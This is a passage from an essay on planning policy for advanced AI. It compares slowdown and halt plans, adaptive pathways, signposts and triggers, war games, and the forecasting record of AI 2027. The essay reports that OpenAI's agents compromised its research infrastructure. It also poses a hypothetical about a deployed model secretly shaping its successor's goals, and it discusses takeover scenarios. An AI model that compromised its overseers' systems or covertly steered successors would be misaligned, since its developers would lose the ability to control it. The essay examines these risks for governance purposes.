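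Bostrom's fuller models add progress in safety research, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and differences in the quality of life before and after superintelligence. He finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours going faster. For many parameter settings, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

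This is closer to Plan C than to Plan A, because most of the delay would come just before superintelligence. Plan A also pauses at that point, but takes about five years to get there. Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and the AI Futures Project is therefore about whether a short pause would be enough. Kokotajlo thinks aligning a superintelligence will probably take more than a year.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

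All of these comparisons depend on a probability for how hard alignment is or how long a deal would last, and people who disagree about those probabilities may reject the answer. Decision theorists have methods that don't require people to agree on them.

One method, minimax regret, starts with a list of possible futures and a score for each plan in each of them. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best score that any plan achieves there. The planner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The scores in the table below are invented for illustration. They run from 0 to 100 and account for losses from delay. Regrets are in brackets.

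| Future | Plan D | Plan C | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intelligence explosion | 95 (0) | 93 (2) | 80 (15) | 70 (25) |
| Alignment takes months | 40 (45) | 80 (5) | 85 (0) | 75 (10) |
| Alignment takes years | 5 (65) | 15 (55) | 70 (0) | 65 (5) |
| Alignment takes decades | 0 (45) | 0 (45) | 15 (30) | 45 (0) |
| Largest regret | 65 | 55 | 30 | 25 |

Racing is the best plan in one future, but it has the largest regret because it fails so badly in the others. Plan S beats Plan A narrowly, and only because of the bottom row, in which alignment takes decades. If the planner rules out that future, Plan A's largest regret falls to 15 and it becomes the best choice. Someone who agrees with Lee and keeps only the top row would race. Planners can use minimax regret without estimating how likely each future is, but they still have to choose which futures to list, and people who disagree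 about the odds will often disagree about that too.

Robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed for problems such as water supply and climate policy, puts less emphasis on choosing the best option. Planners use a computer to test a plan they like under thousands of combinations of assumptions. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to address it, and test again.

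Nobody seems to have done a full numerical comparison for *AI 2040*, but its critics have done parts of one by hand. Davidson found that Plan A does badly when the deal ends late and nobody destroys the chips. Larsen's variant, which limits compute instead of algorithms, addresses that failure, though it would give up some of the compute that might make safer designs practical. A full analysis would also test the variant in futures where a new algorithm needs very little compute, because it looks weakest there.

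The same approach can identify steps worth taking under several plans. Plans A and S both need inspectors who can tell whether a data centre is training a model, and Plan C+ needs auditors who know how companies divide their compute. Better security against theft helps under all of these plans, and under Plan C it protects the lead that the company intends to use up. If there is no intelligence explosion, the regret from having paid for these steps is small. Kokotajlo estimates that the first verification hardware would cost under $10 billion, so a government could order it before deciding whether it wanted a slowdown or a halt.

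## Moving from one option to another

Most of the options can be stages of one plan. A country might start with light regulation, slow its own companies down, sign a treaty, and go back to racing if the treaty fails. A government that orders verification hardware before deciding between a slowdown and a halt is treating both as possible later stages. Planners therefore need to know which moves are still possible from each stage, and for how long.

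### A method from Dutch water management

Dutch water planners build dikes and pumps that have to last decades, without knowing how far the sea will rise. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) suggests planning a sequence of actions instead of looking for the single best action.

Planners first define success, which in the Rhine delta means no floods for 100 years and a water shortage no more than about once a decade. They then work out each action's tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer achieves that goal. The date when those conditions arrive is the action's sell-by date, which comes sooner if the climate changes quickly. Planners monitor signposts, such as the sea level, and choose a trigger for each, the value at which they will act.

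The result looks like a metro map. Each action is a line that ends at its tipping point, and transfer stations show where planners can switch to another action. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Two of the four replacements would work for the rest of the century in every climate scenario, a third would last only about five years, and the fourth would last the century in all scenarios but one.

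The map also shows which choices rule out others. The IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake, stores fresh water for dry summers. The government could let the lake rise with the sea, or keep it at its present level and build huge pumps. Choosing the pumps to control flooding would rule out raising the lake to store extra water for droughts.

### A small pathway for AI

Suppose the goal is that outside evaluators always finish checking a new AI model before its developer uses it to build the next one, and that a check takes two months. A simple pathway might have four stages:

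| Stage | Stops working when | Signpost | Possible next stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules | Models arrive faster than evaluators can check them | Time between models | Domestic limits, treaty |
| Domestic limits | A foreign company is about to overtake | Size of the national lead | Treaty, or back to racing |
| Verified slowdown | Inspectors lose track of too many chips | Share of chips unaccounted for | Halt, or back to domestic limits |
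| Halt | Hidden chips are enough to train a dangerous model | Compute needed for a given capability | Slowdown, once alignment improves |

The triggers depend on how long each move takes. Suppose new models arrive every six months, and automated research shortens that gap by a month every quarter. In a year the gap will be two months, and after that the reporting rules will fail. If domestic limits take nine months to bring into force, the government has to start in three months, when the gap is still five months. Evaluators will then have more than twice the time they need, so many people will think it is too early to act.

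If automation stalls instead, the gap may never shrink that far, and reporting rules could be enough indefinitely. The government has to watch the gap and have the limits ready, but it doesn't have to predict which of these will happen.

### Moves between MIRI's four scenarios

Barnett and Scher's tree shows how their four scenarios could lead to one another, though they note that one could draw many more connections. They present most of the requirements for each move as open research questions.

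The move from light regulation to a national project needs the least agreement. The US government would have to discover an AI ability it refused to leave in private hands, such as the ability to help design new weapons. It would also want to know how large a lead it would gain by pooling the country's chips, and whether company leaders would cooperate.

Light regulation could also give way to mutual threats of sabotage without the US government choosing this. This would happen if rivals became worried about American AI while American data centres were still easy to attack.

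Moving from light regulation to an off switch would probably take a warning shot, an incident serious enough to frighten governments but not to disable them. Barnett and Scher suggest that export controls and reporting requirements could make this move easier later. World leaders could also decide tomorrow to build the switch, though building it would probably take months or more.

The leaders of a national project could move to a halt if they recognised that the project was too dangerous, but they might have to give up their own power. They would also have to persuade other countries to stop their projects, though there might be only a few left. Leaders who had spent years trying to dominate China would struggle to gain its trust.

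Countries that rely on the threat of sabotage could move towards a treaty in steps. Deterrence depends on seeing what rivals are doing, and agreements could make this easier, for example by allowing some monitoring, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights. Countries could also scrap some of their data centres, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, so that a cheater would need longer to get ahead. With enough of these measures, they would have something very like an off switch.

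This route may close once AI systems can do AI research themselves, because a cheater could then advance quickly even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete their most capable models, and Barnett and Scher think it would be difficult to verify that they had. Countries could also move the other way, from an agreement to threats of sabotage, if one side caught the other cheating.

### Option value, and whether to start with chips or algorithms

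Option value is the added value of being able to choose later rather than committing now to the choice that looks best today. It is zero if nothing planners could learn would change their minds. Anthropic appealed to a similar idea when it called for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI, according to The Decoder.

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, uses option value to argue about the order of steps within a slowdown. *AI 2040*'s Plan A restrains algorithmic progress and lets the stock of chips grow, which creates the "dry tinder" Davidson worries about. The alternative is banning new data centres and chip factories and letting capability grow slowly through better algorithms. Davidson isn't sure which is safer. More chips would let companies run very large models that reason in readable text, whereas better algorithms may produce smaller models whose reasoning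 people can't read.

Governments will learn more about this choice as they go, including whether they can eliminate covert projects and reliably destroy a cheater's data centres. If they have started with algorithms, they can switch by building more data centres, though this takes a while. If they have started with chips, switching means destroying data centres and factories that have become enormously valuable. Davidson therefore leans towards starting with algorithms.

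Some invented numbers show how strong this argument could be. Suppose the safer route avoids AI takeover 80% of the time and the other 50%, and planners find out after a few years which is which. If they started with algorithms and chips turn out to be safer, they switch and succeed 75% of the time. If they started with chips and algorithms turn out to be safer, they are stuck at 50%. If p is the probability that chips are the safer route, the chances of success are

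Algorithms first: 75p + 80(1 − p) per cent
Chips first: 80p + 50(1 − p) per cent

Starting with chips is better only if p is above about 86%, so planners who think chips are probably safer, but aren't nearly certain, should still start with algorithms.

But the calculation assumes that governments can undo a start with algorithms, which may be false. Davidson admits that better algorithms are likely to leak to covert projects, and governments can't destroy a leaked algorithm the way they can destroy a data centre. If leaks cut the chance of success after a late switch from 75% to 40%, starting with chips is better whenever p is above 43%.

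The argument therefore depends heavily on security. Davidson suggests favouring algorithms that work only at very large scale, and designing them together with special chips so that the algorithms run badly on other hardware. Starting with algorithms looks better if these measures work, but otherwise it is unclear which starting point leaves more options.

### Domestic rules first, or a treaty?

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China sign their deal before either country seriously regulates its own companies. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought it might be good to start with domestic rules and expand them into an international agreement as soon as possible.

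Domestic rules in the United States would slow the Chinese companies that copy American models. They might also prompt China to adopt similar rules for its own safety, which would create an international regime without a signed agreement. If China didn't, American regulators would still gain experience useful for a later treaty, and the government could let its companies speed up again if China was about to take the lead.

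A treaty signed before verification equipment is ready could also be expensive, because two rival countries might have to switch off most of their advanced chips to convince each other that they had stopped. A domestic pause, by contrast, needs only auditors whom the US government trusts.

One reader objected that if AI is as dangerous as the AI Futures Project fears, it is even more important for the West to get there first. This is a poor argument if the danger is that nobody can control the AI, but the lead does limit how long the domestic stage can last. By the project's estimate, a complete American stop would use up the lead in about a year. If American progress were instead 3.5 times slower, as under the compute rule described earlier, the lead would last

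12 ÷ (1 − 1/3.5) ≈ 17 months.

The domestic stage might therefore last just long enough for engineers to get a treaty's verification equipment working, but only if they started on its first day. Kokotajlo expects that work to take six to 18 months. A government that waited to see how its domestic rules worked before preparing for a treaty would probably run out of time.

Another objection is that the domestic stage may start too late. The project believes the US government could require a slowdown immediately, but another reader argued that no existing statute clearly permits it. The reader estimated that passing a law and writing the rules would take four to six years. If that work began in August 2026, the rules would arrive between 2030 and 2032, whereas the project's median dates for fully automated coding run from 2027 to 2030.

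A third reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks and when COVID-19 arrived. Both readers have a point. Congress can act quickly after a disaster, but it will then probably pass whatever draft is available. Supporters of domestic limits should therefore have a bill ready, even if they expect nobody to vote for it this year.

How domestic rules are enforced also affects how easily they can be extended into a treaty. The project thinks whistleblowers and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce a limit on American companies' use of compute, but China would have little reason to trust American whistleblowers. China might trust measuring devices on a data centre's network cables, so a domestic rule that used them would be easier to extend. IFP similarly recommends that the US government and industry build one fully verifiable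 data centre, which would be useful whether or not a deal followed.

### Signposts now in use

Companies have started to publish figures that could serve as signposts. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so a change in how those models rate the work could change the result.

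OpenAI found that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) explains in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to serve models. A planner who watched only the average could miss when the last difficult kind of task became automatable, and that moment may matter most.

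By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation. But people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI found that the agents did very little high-level planning.

Different measures can also lead to different conclusions about whether a trigger has been reached. Suppose a government had decided to act once AI doubled the pace of research. In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's October estimate was about twice the earlier pace, with a wide margin of error. Officials could have cited METR's estimate to justify acting or Anthropic's report to justify waiting.

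Signposts can also stop being useful as models improve. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI can reproduce published research, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had mastered the test fifteen months later. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of "at least" 16 hours, because METR had too few longer tasks. Anthropic says public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so outsiders need evidence from inside the companies.

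Auditors' access to AI companies is mostly voluntary. One of the project's readers pointed out that a company can cooperate with auditors until a finding would interfere with training, and then restrict their access. AI auditors would probably need a legal right of entry, like the one bank examiners have, before a government could rely on their findings.

### What happens when a trigger fires

Most of the published figures are signposts without triggers, because no action is attached to them. Companies do attach actions to their own capability thresholds, and OpenAI twice responded to a warning over the summer.

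On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This shows a company can stop quickly, but the signpost was an incident that had already happened.

On 7 August, early evidence suggested that the Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyber abilities in OpenAI's framework. The company restricted Astra to more secure research environments. Over the next week, compute assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI studied fell by 59.2%, while compute assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. Together, these figures imply that total compute fell by about 2%.

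As intended, the trigger reduced the compute researchers used on the model that worried OpenAI, but it hardly reduced the company's research overall. To slow an entire industry, a government would need rules about where the spare compute could go, which is why the August proposals reserve shares of compute for customers and safety research.

Companies can also easily remove their own triggers, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to slow down unilaterally. Government thresholds for automated research, such as those IFP proposes, might appeal both to people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is possible and to people who fear one. The doubters give up little because they expect nobody to reach the threshold, while those who fear an explosion get a commitment before it starts.

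### Choosing which questions to ask

Planners can't monitor everything, so they need to know which signposts are most informative. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, developed a method called conditional trees for this. Interviewers ask experts which events, by a certain date, would most change their forecast of a distant outcome. Forecasters then estimate how likely each event is, and what their forecast of the outcome would be if the event happened and if it didn't. Further questions can branch from each answer, forming a tree.

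Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI takeover at 20% and considers two questions:

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Average change in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead 80% of one company's research by 2028? | 50% | 22% | 18% | 2 points |
| Will investigators catch a deployed model secretly shaping its successor's goals by 2028? | 10% | 56% | 16% | 7.2 points |

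The second question is far more informative, although the answer will probably be no. For an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance, even a huge change in the forecast would add little to the average.

In *Conditional Trees* (2024), the institute tried the method on the risk of human extinction from AI. Its questions resolving by 2030 were, on average, about nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. Only eight forecasters supplied the probabilities behind this comparison, so the exact factor is unreliable, but the popular questions seem to have been poor signposts.

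An informative question may not help a government decide what to do. If an official would support a treaty at any risk above 10%, neither answer to the second question changes the decision. Planners should therefore ask forecasters how likely each plan is to succeed given each answer, and look for answers that change which plan is best.

### If takeoff lasts months

Water planners can work with rough dates. Haasnoot and colleagues consider it enough to know that a tipping point will arrive in about 50 years, and no sooner than 40. But in a fast AI takeoff, the time between a warning and the danger could be shorter than the time it takes to agree on a response.

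How early a trigger has to be depends on how fast the signpost moves. If a measured capability doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the trigger has to be at or below

2^(−L/d)

of the dangerous level. IFP cites a doubling time of about seven months for the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The other columns show faster progress.

| Time needed to respond | Doubling every 7 months | Every 3.5 months | Every month |
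|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 91% | 82% | 50% |
| 6 months | 55% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 21 months | 12.5% | 1.6% | Practically zero |

If capability doubles every seven months, a government that needs 21 months to respond has to start when capability is at an eighth of the dangerous level. That might be politically possible. If progress speeds up to a doubling every month, a response that slow has no sensible trigger, because the government would have to start when the signpost had barely moved.

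A government could respond too late even if it had set a trigger in advance. By Anthropic's figures, a trigger of 1% of research led by AI would have been reached sometime between February and August. If the government then needed nine months to respond, it would not yet have acted when the share reached 26%.

Triggers can work in a fast takeoff only if the response is ready and somebody already has the authority to use it. Laws, trained auditors and verification equipment have to be in place before anyone knows whether they will be needed. Even then, if capability doubles every month, a month's delay while evaluators disagree about test results could be too long.

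Some rules avoid this problem because nobody has to decide when they should take effect. The nine-month age limit on models used for AI research, for example, becomes more restrictive automatically as progress speeds up. Pachocki's proposed capability limits make stopping the default until companies reach a safety milestone. Under such a rule, confusion about the evidence would prolong the stop instead of letting the race continue. But companies would have to accept the rule before takeoff began, and it would cause some unnecessary delays if takeoff turned out to be slow.

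## Testing the maps: exercises, track record and bias

Nobody can run an intelligence explosion twice to see which policy works better, so scenario planners test their work in other ways. They write a story in which a policy succeeds and look for the point where it stops being plausible. They have people play governments and companies, and they compare old scenarios with what has happened since. But a good story can mislead its writers as well as its readers, and psychologists have studied how for more than forty years.

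### Writing the story in which a policy works

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, a post from October 2025, explains how scenario scrutiny works. A writer starts from the future they expect, adds a policy, and tries to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point the writer asks what happens next and whether anyone could do better for themselves by acting differently. If a company or country could, the writer has to explain why it doesn't.

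One of the post's examples is strict liability, which makes AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause even if they took reasonable care. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and events follow *AI 2027* until OpenBrain has to choose between relying on a possibly misaligned Agent-4 and losing its lead to DeepCent. The law may have prevented some risky product releases earlier, but it hardly affects this decision, because no customer is using Agent-4 and no court would be left to enforce the law after an AI takeover.

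A supporter of liability could answer that the main danger is people misusing AI, in which case the courts survive and the law makes companies more careful. The supporter could also say that liability is only one part of a package. The post accepts both answers. For a modest policy, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to change the original to produce it. This shows which danger the two sides are arguing about, though it won't settle whether liability is a good idea.

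The same questions expose gaps in other proposals. Someone who wants to "beat China" to advanced AI has to say what the United States would do with a year's lead while China hurried to catch up, and someone who wants to retrain workers has to name jobs that AI won't take next. The project also found a mistake in its own scenario. The United States and China were meant to agree to a pause before AI automated coding, but much of the equipment for verifying a pause didn't exist. The team added a crash programme to build it earlier in the story, and changed its current policy priorities as well.

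A plausible success story is a low bar. The post compares it to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which a client should demand but which doesn't win the contract. The writer also controls everyone in the story, including the opponents. One reader objected that the equilibrium test is useless for leaders who act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The post allows irrational actors if the writer explains their behaviour, but a determined writer could explain away almost any inconvenience this way.

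Failing the test can also mislead. *AI 2027* couldn't make a longer slowdown believable, but *AI 2040*, published fifteen months later by the same team, presented one. It placed the deal before the intelligence explosion, when countries have more room to negotiate. A writer who stopped after the first attempt might have concluded that no deal was possible, when the failure was a sign that a deal has to come early.

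Outsiders are probably better at testing a scenario than its writer is. Davidson found the dry tinder problem in Plan A by working through the project's numbers, which he could do only because the project had published them.

### Acting it out

In a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and companies and respond to one another, so no single writer controls the story. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them, but an opposing player can think of some of them.

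Intelligence Rising is one of the best-documented simulation games about AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024, which took almost 200 hours in all. Players represent at least four governments or companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, and race to develop radically transformative AI. The game began in 2018 as free-form role play, and its designers gave it fixed rules the following year.

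An outside specialist questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen, and grouped the recurring behaviour into twelve patterns. Several of them bear on the options for slowing AI down:

- Companies usually race, and they stress safety to governments while often neglecting it internally.
- Teams form national blocs, and several teams often reach transformative AI at the same time.
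- The bloc that is losing often uses military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.
- Governments react slowly, and American elections disrupt long-term plans.
- Cooperation usually needs a government to impose it, and deception is common even after an agreement.

Stealing models and algorithms was also among the most common moves. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate. The facilitators came away more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China "winning" the race, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states.

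Some of this fits what has happened since. The leading American companies are close in capability, and Congress hasn't caught up with them. But in 2026 company leaders asked for limits on their industry before any government tried to impose them, whereas in the games the pressure to cooperate usually came from governments.

The players' choices are weak evidence about what governments would do. Players make decisions over an afternoon rather than a term in office, and the wars they start have no real casualties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching between presidents of different parties, so their portrayals of Chinese leaders deserve even less trust. The designers also built the game around a race and intended it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is unsurprising that players race and catastrophes follow.

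More games wouldn't fix this. If a theft had occurred in all 43, a statistician could be 95% confident that it would occur in at least 93% of games like them:

0.05^(1/43) ≈ 0.93

That would be a reliable fact about the game, but whether it applied to China's leaders would still depend on how much the players resembled them.

Role play can predict some real decisions. Kesten Green, who studies forecasting, had students act out eight real conflicts, including a labour dispute and a hostile takeover bid. He reported in 2005 that the role players reached the actual decision about 60% of the time, roughly twice as often as game theorists who had only read about the conflicts predicted it. Acting out both sides seems to improve predictions more than thinking about them does. But these were familiar kinds of dispute with few possible outcomes, and nobody knows whether the result applies to superintelligence.

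The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*. It values them because each player follows the incentives of a role, so the resulting stories are roughly an equilibrium, in which no one has a clear reason to act differently. But the exercises can be circular. If the organizers taught the players what a company or a misaligned AI wants, the players will tend to confirm the story the organizers were already writing.

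In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants play senior American officials who have to advise on a crisis, such as China reaching AGI first. Because all the participants are on the same side, the exercises can't show how Beijing would respond, but they can reveal gaps in what officials would need to know. If nobody in the room can say who has the authority to order an inspection of a data centre, the exercise has found a real problem, even if the rest of it was unrealistic.

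### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project regularly compares its AI 2027 scenario with events. If the world seems roughly on track, it estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and stretches or shrinks the remaining dates to match. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the pace in February at about 65% of the scenario's. The scenario's takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029.

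The 65% is sensitive to how the project averaged its predictions. It first averaged them within categories, such as compute and revenue, and then combined the categories. If it had treated all 15 predictions equally, the average would have been 75% and the median 84%. Equal weighting gives more influence to compute, which accounts for seven of the predictions and mostly grew as predicted. At 84%, takeoff would begin in about May 2027 instead of December.

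The accuracy of individual predictions varies a lot. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the $18 billion predicted.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on the bug-fixing test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they did. *AI 2027* also overestimated the test score, but its revenue forecast was much more accurate. The AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

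In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the estimated pace to about 70–90%. After METR published its assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI's contribution to the speed of progress was now five months ahead of the story.

| 2026 | Events compared with *AI 2027* | Kokotajlo's forecast at the time |
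|---|---|---|
| February | About 65% of the pace | AI automates coding in 2029 |
| April | No new estimate | AI automates coding in mid-2028 |
| August | 70–90% of the pace | AI automates coding in November 2027 |
| November | Five months ahead on AI-driven acceleration | AI outdoes human AI researchers in 2027 |

Forecasts had moved the other way in 2025, and Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reminded readers in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had promised to update in both directions. Honest forecasters should do this, but the revisions also show how little readers can rely on a single date. At the time of the August update, the acceleration that the project now believes it saw in November had less than a 4% chance under the most aggressive version of its model.

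The new figure combines METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed with its guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Counting that share on a logarithmic scale gives roughly the project's figure:

2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Applied to METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the same calculation gives an AI contribution of 1.2 to 2.4. If the contribution is 1.2, the world is probably well behind the story. METR also reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

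If the project's latest forecasts are right, its *AI 2040* scenario is already out of date. Everyone who wrote the November post now expects AI to outdo human AI researchers in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows progress. They put the chance of top-expert AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. These forecasts replace Kokotajlo's earlier median of the end of 2028 for fully automated research. On the new dates, the 2029 deal in *AI 2040* would come after AI had overtaken human researchers. The group now calls for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

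Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are reacting too strongly to METR's report, whose evidence concerns AI doing AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI will automate this research, but think progress will then stall for lack of data from other fields, so the report shouldn't change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that more compute for experiments explains much of the acceleration. The first point seems right, but it matters less for a government deciding whether to limit automated research, which would have to decide before anyone knew whether progress would stall.

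### Better on technology than on politics

The story's political predictions have done worse. In *AI 2027*'s section on mid-2026, titled "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI efforts and pours chips into them. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says this doesn't seem to have happened. The story also has OpenBrain secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by then. The project's writers doubt that OpenAI and Anthropic have reached that standard, since neither is yet secure against AI agents. Their biggest error was in predicting AI's public salience. The survey they chose to track it showed no rise, but they think AI is plainly more prominent than a year ago and that they may have picked a poor measure.

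AI 2027 was closer on some of the facts that shape the race. It put China about six months behind the best American models, and one index put the gap at about four. The project still considers its estimate of China's share of the world's AI compute reasonable. But the scenario put OpenBrain, its fictional leading American company, three to nine months ahead of its competitors, and by February the project put the real gap between the top American companies at no more than two months. The scenario also includes nothing like the events of autumn 2026, when the heads of rival companies publicly backed limits on all of them.

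The forecasts have been most accurate about how fast AI improves, but most of the branch points on the map are decisions by governments and companies. Someone choosing among plans most needs accurate predictions of those decisions. A good record on benchmarks is only slight evidence that the forecasters know what a president would do if an alignment team raised the alarm.

Their method of grading also makes the story hard to refute. If events move more slowly than predicted, they stretch the dates and keep the plot. The authors themselves make the important judgement, which is whether the world is "roughly on track" with their story or going somewhere else entirely.

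### Ten likely steps

Suppose a plan needs ten things to go right, and each has a 90% chance if the previous ones have. The chance that all ten go right is

0.9^10 ≈ 35%

Readers who find each step of a plan likely tend to find the whole plan likely, and added detail can make it seem even more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman used the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating a combination of events as more probable than one of the events alone. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high, although an invasion was only one of the ways relations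 could have broken down.

Plan A looks exposed to this because it seems to need six things to go right: inspectors find nearly all the chips, the monitoring works, other chip-making countries join, regulators avoid approving a dangerous model, alignment research succeeds, and the deal lasts until it does. If all six were essential, Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding takeover would require each to have about a 95% chance. But the project gives the deal only about an even chance of lasting ten years, so the six can't all be essential.

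The multiplication can mislead in several ways. If the steps depend on a common cause, such as competent governments, they may all succeed or fail together, and the chance of ten successes could be as high as 90%. Fallbacks help as well. Making one of the ten steps certain raises the total only from 35% to 39%. Giving every step a backup that works half the time raises it to

0.95^10 ≈ 60%

A plan's designers may therefore gain more from asking what happens when each step fails than from perfecting the step they worry about most.

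A critic can also make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. In *AI 2027*, the AI adopts one particular set of goals, and Lifland told AXRP that the authors gave those goals a chance of perhaps 10 or 20%. That hardly counts against the broader prediction of a takeover, because an AI with different goals might take over too. Twenty separate routes to disaster with a 2% chance each would add up to 40%. Good outcomes can also come about by several routes. Alignment may prove easy, progress may stall, or companies may catch their mistakes in time, and none of these requires anyone to follow a plan.

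### What scenarios do to probability estimates

Working through several detailed scenarios can distort experts' forecasts, even though it might be expected to curb overconfidence. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades scoring experts' political forecasts, reported this effect in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists to estimate the chances of several possible futures, such as Quebec leaving Canada, and then to work through detailed scenarios for them. Their estimates rose until the chances of mutually exclusive futures added up to well over 100%. The distortion was larger among experts who drew on many ideas than among those who relied on one big theory, although the first group had been the better forecasters.

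For example, suppose an official gives three futures probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After reading a vivid story about each, the official finds them all easier to imagine and raises the numbers to 60%, 50% and 40%. These add up to 150%, and scaling them down to total 100% gives 40%, 33% and 27%. The most likely future has dropped ten points, although the official has learned nothing new.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges in its scrutiny post that writing a scenario in painstaking detail may lead the writer to overestimate its likelihood, since people rate easily imagined events as more probable. It also admits that readers can't tell which details the writer is sure of, because a narrative has no natural place for a phrase like "with 38% probability".

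A subtler risk is that readers will underestimate the futures that nobody writes up. *AI 2040* gives its five rated plans odds that leave only about a tenth of the probability for a halt and anything unforeseen. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with a final branch for "all other problems". When they removed several major causes, the share that people gave to that last branch should have grown about sixfold, but it only roughly doubled. Car mechanics did little better. Readers of a map with five plans may likewise come to believe that the world has to follow one of them.

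The few controlled studies of scenario planning as a method are more encouraging. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) had management students work on a business decision with different planning tools. Those who used scenario planning scored higher on decision quality and were less prone to framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same option is described as a loss instead of a gain. But the students had no careers at stake, and one exercise can't show whether the effect lasts.

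Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) ran field experiments with experts who plan transport infrastructure. Working with several scenarios made the experts neither more nor less confident overall. They liked an investment more after a scenario in which it was useful, and less after one in which it was useless. They also came to prefer more flexible investments.

That finding should worry anyone who reads only one scenario. If readers judge a policy by how it fares in the scenarios they read, whoever chooses those scenarios has a good deal of influence over the policy. An official who has read only *AI 2040* will probably think better of verification than one who has read only a scenario in which a covert project escapes the inspectors. The preference for flexibility is more encouraging because it suggests that using several scenarios can help planners keep their options open.

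### Race stories and missing futures

Some critics fear that vivid stories about a race encourage people to race. *AI 2027* gives this fear some support, because in its happier ending a president turns down a deal, pools the country's chips and wins, and an official could read that as instructions.

The authors reply that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they aimed for accuracy. They also wrote the worse ending, in which America refuses a Chinese offer and everyone later dies, and Lifland told AXRP that what became *AI 2040* was an attempt to show what governments should do instead. He thinks many readers of *AI 2027* changed their views in the right direction about how soon powerful AI could come, and that people who entered AI safety because of it probably have a clearer picture of the danger. These replies are reasonable, but they concern what the authors intended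 and what sympathetic readers took away. Neither side has much evidence yet, though somebody could test the charge by giving different stories to randomly chosen officials and then asking them about export controls or a treaty.

The title distorted how people read the story. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year (the mode) for the arrival of AGI, but their medians were later because of a long tail of slower possibilities. Lifland says that more readers than he expected fixed on the exact date, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the page to correct the misunderstanding.

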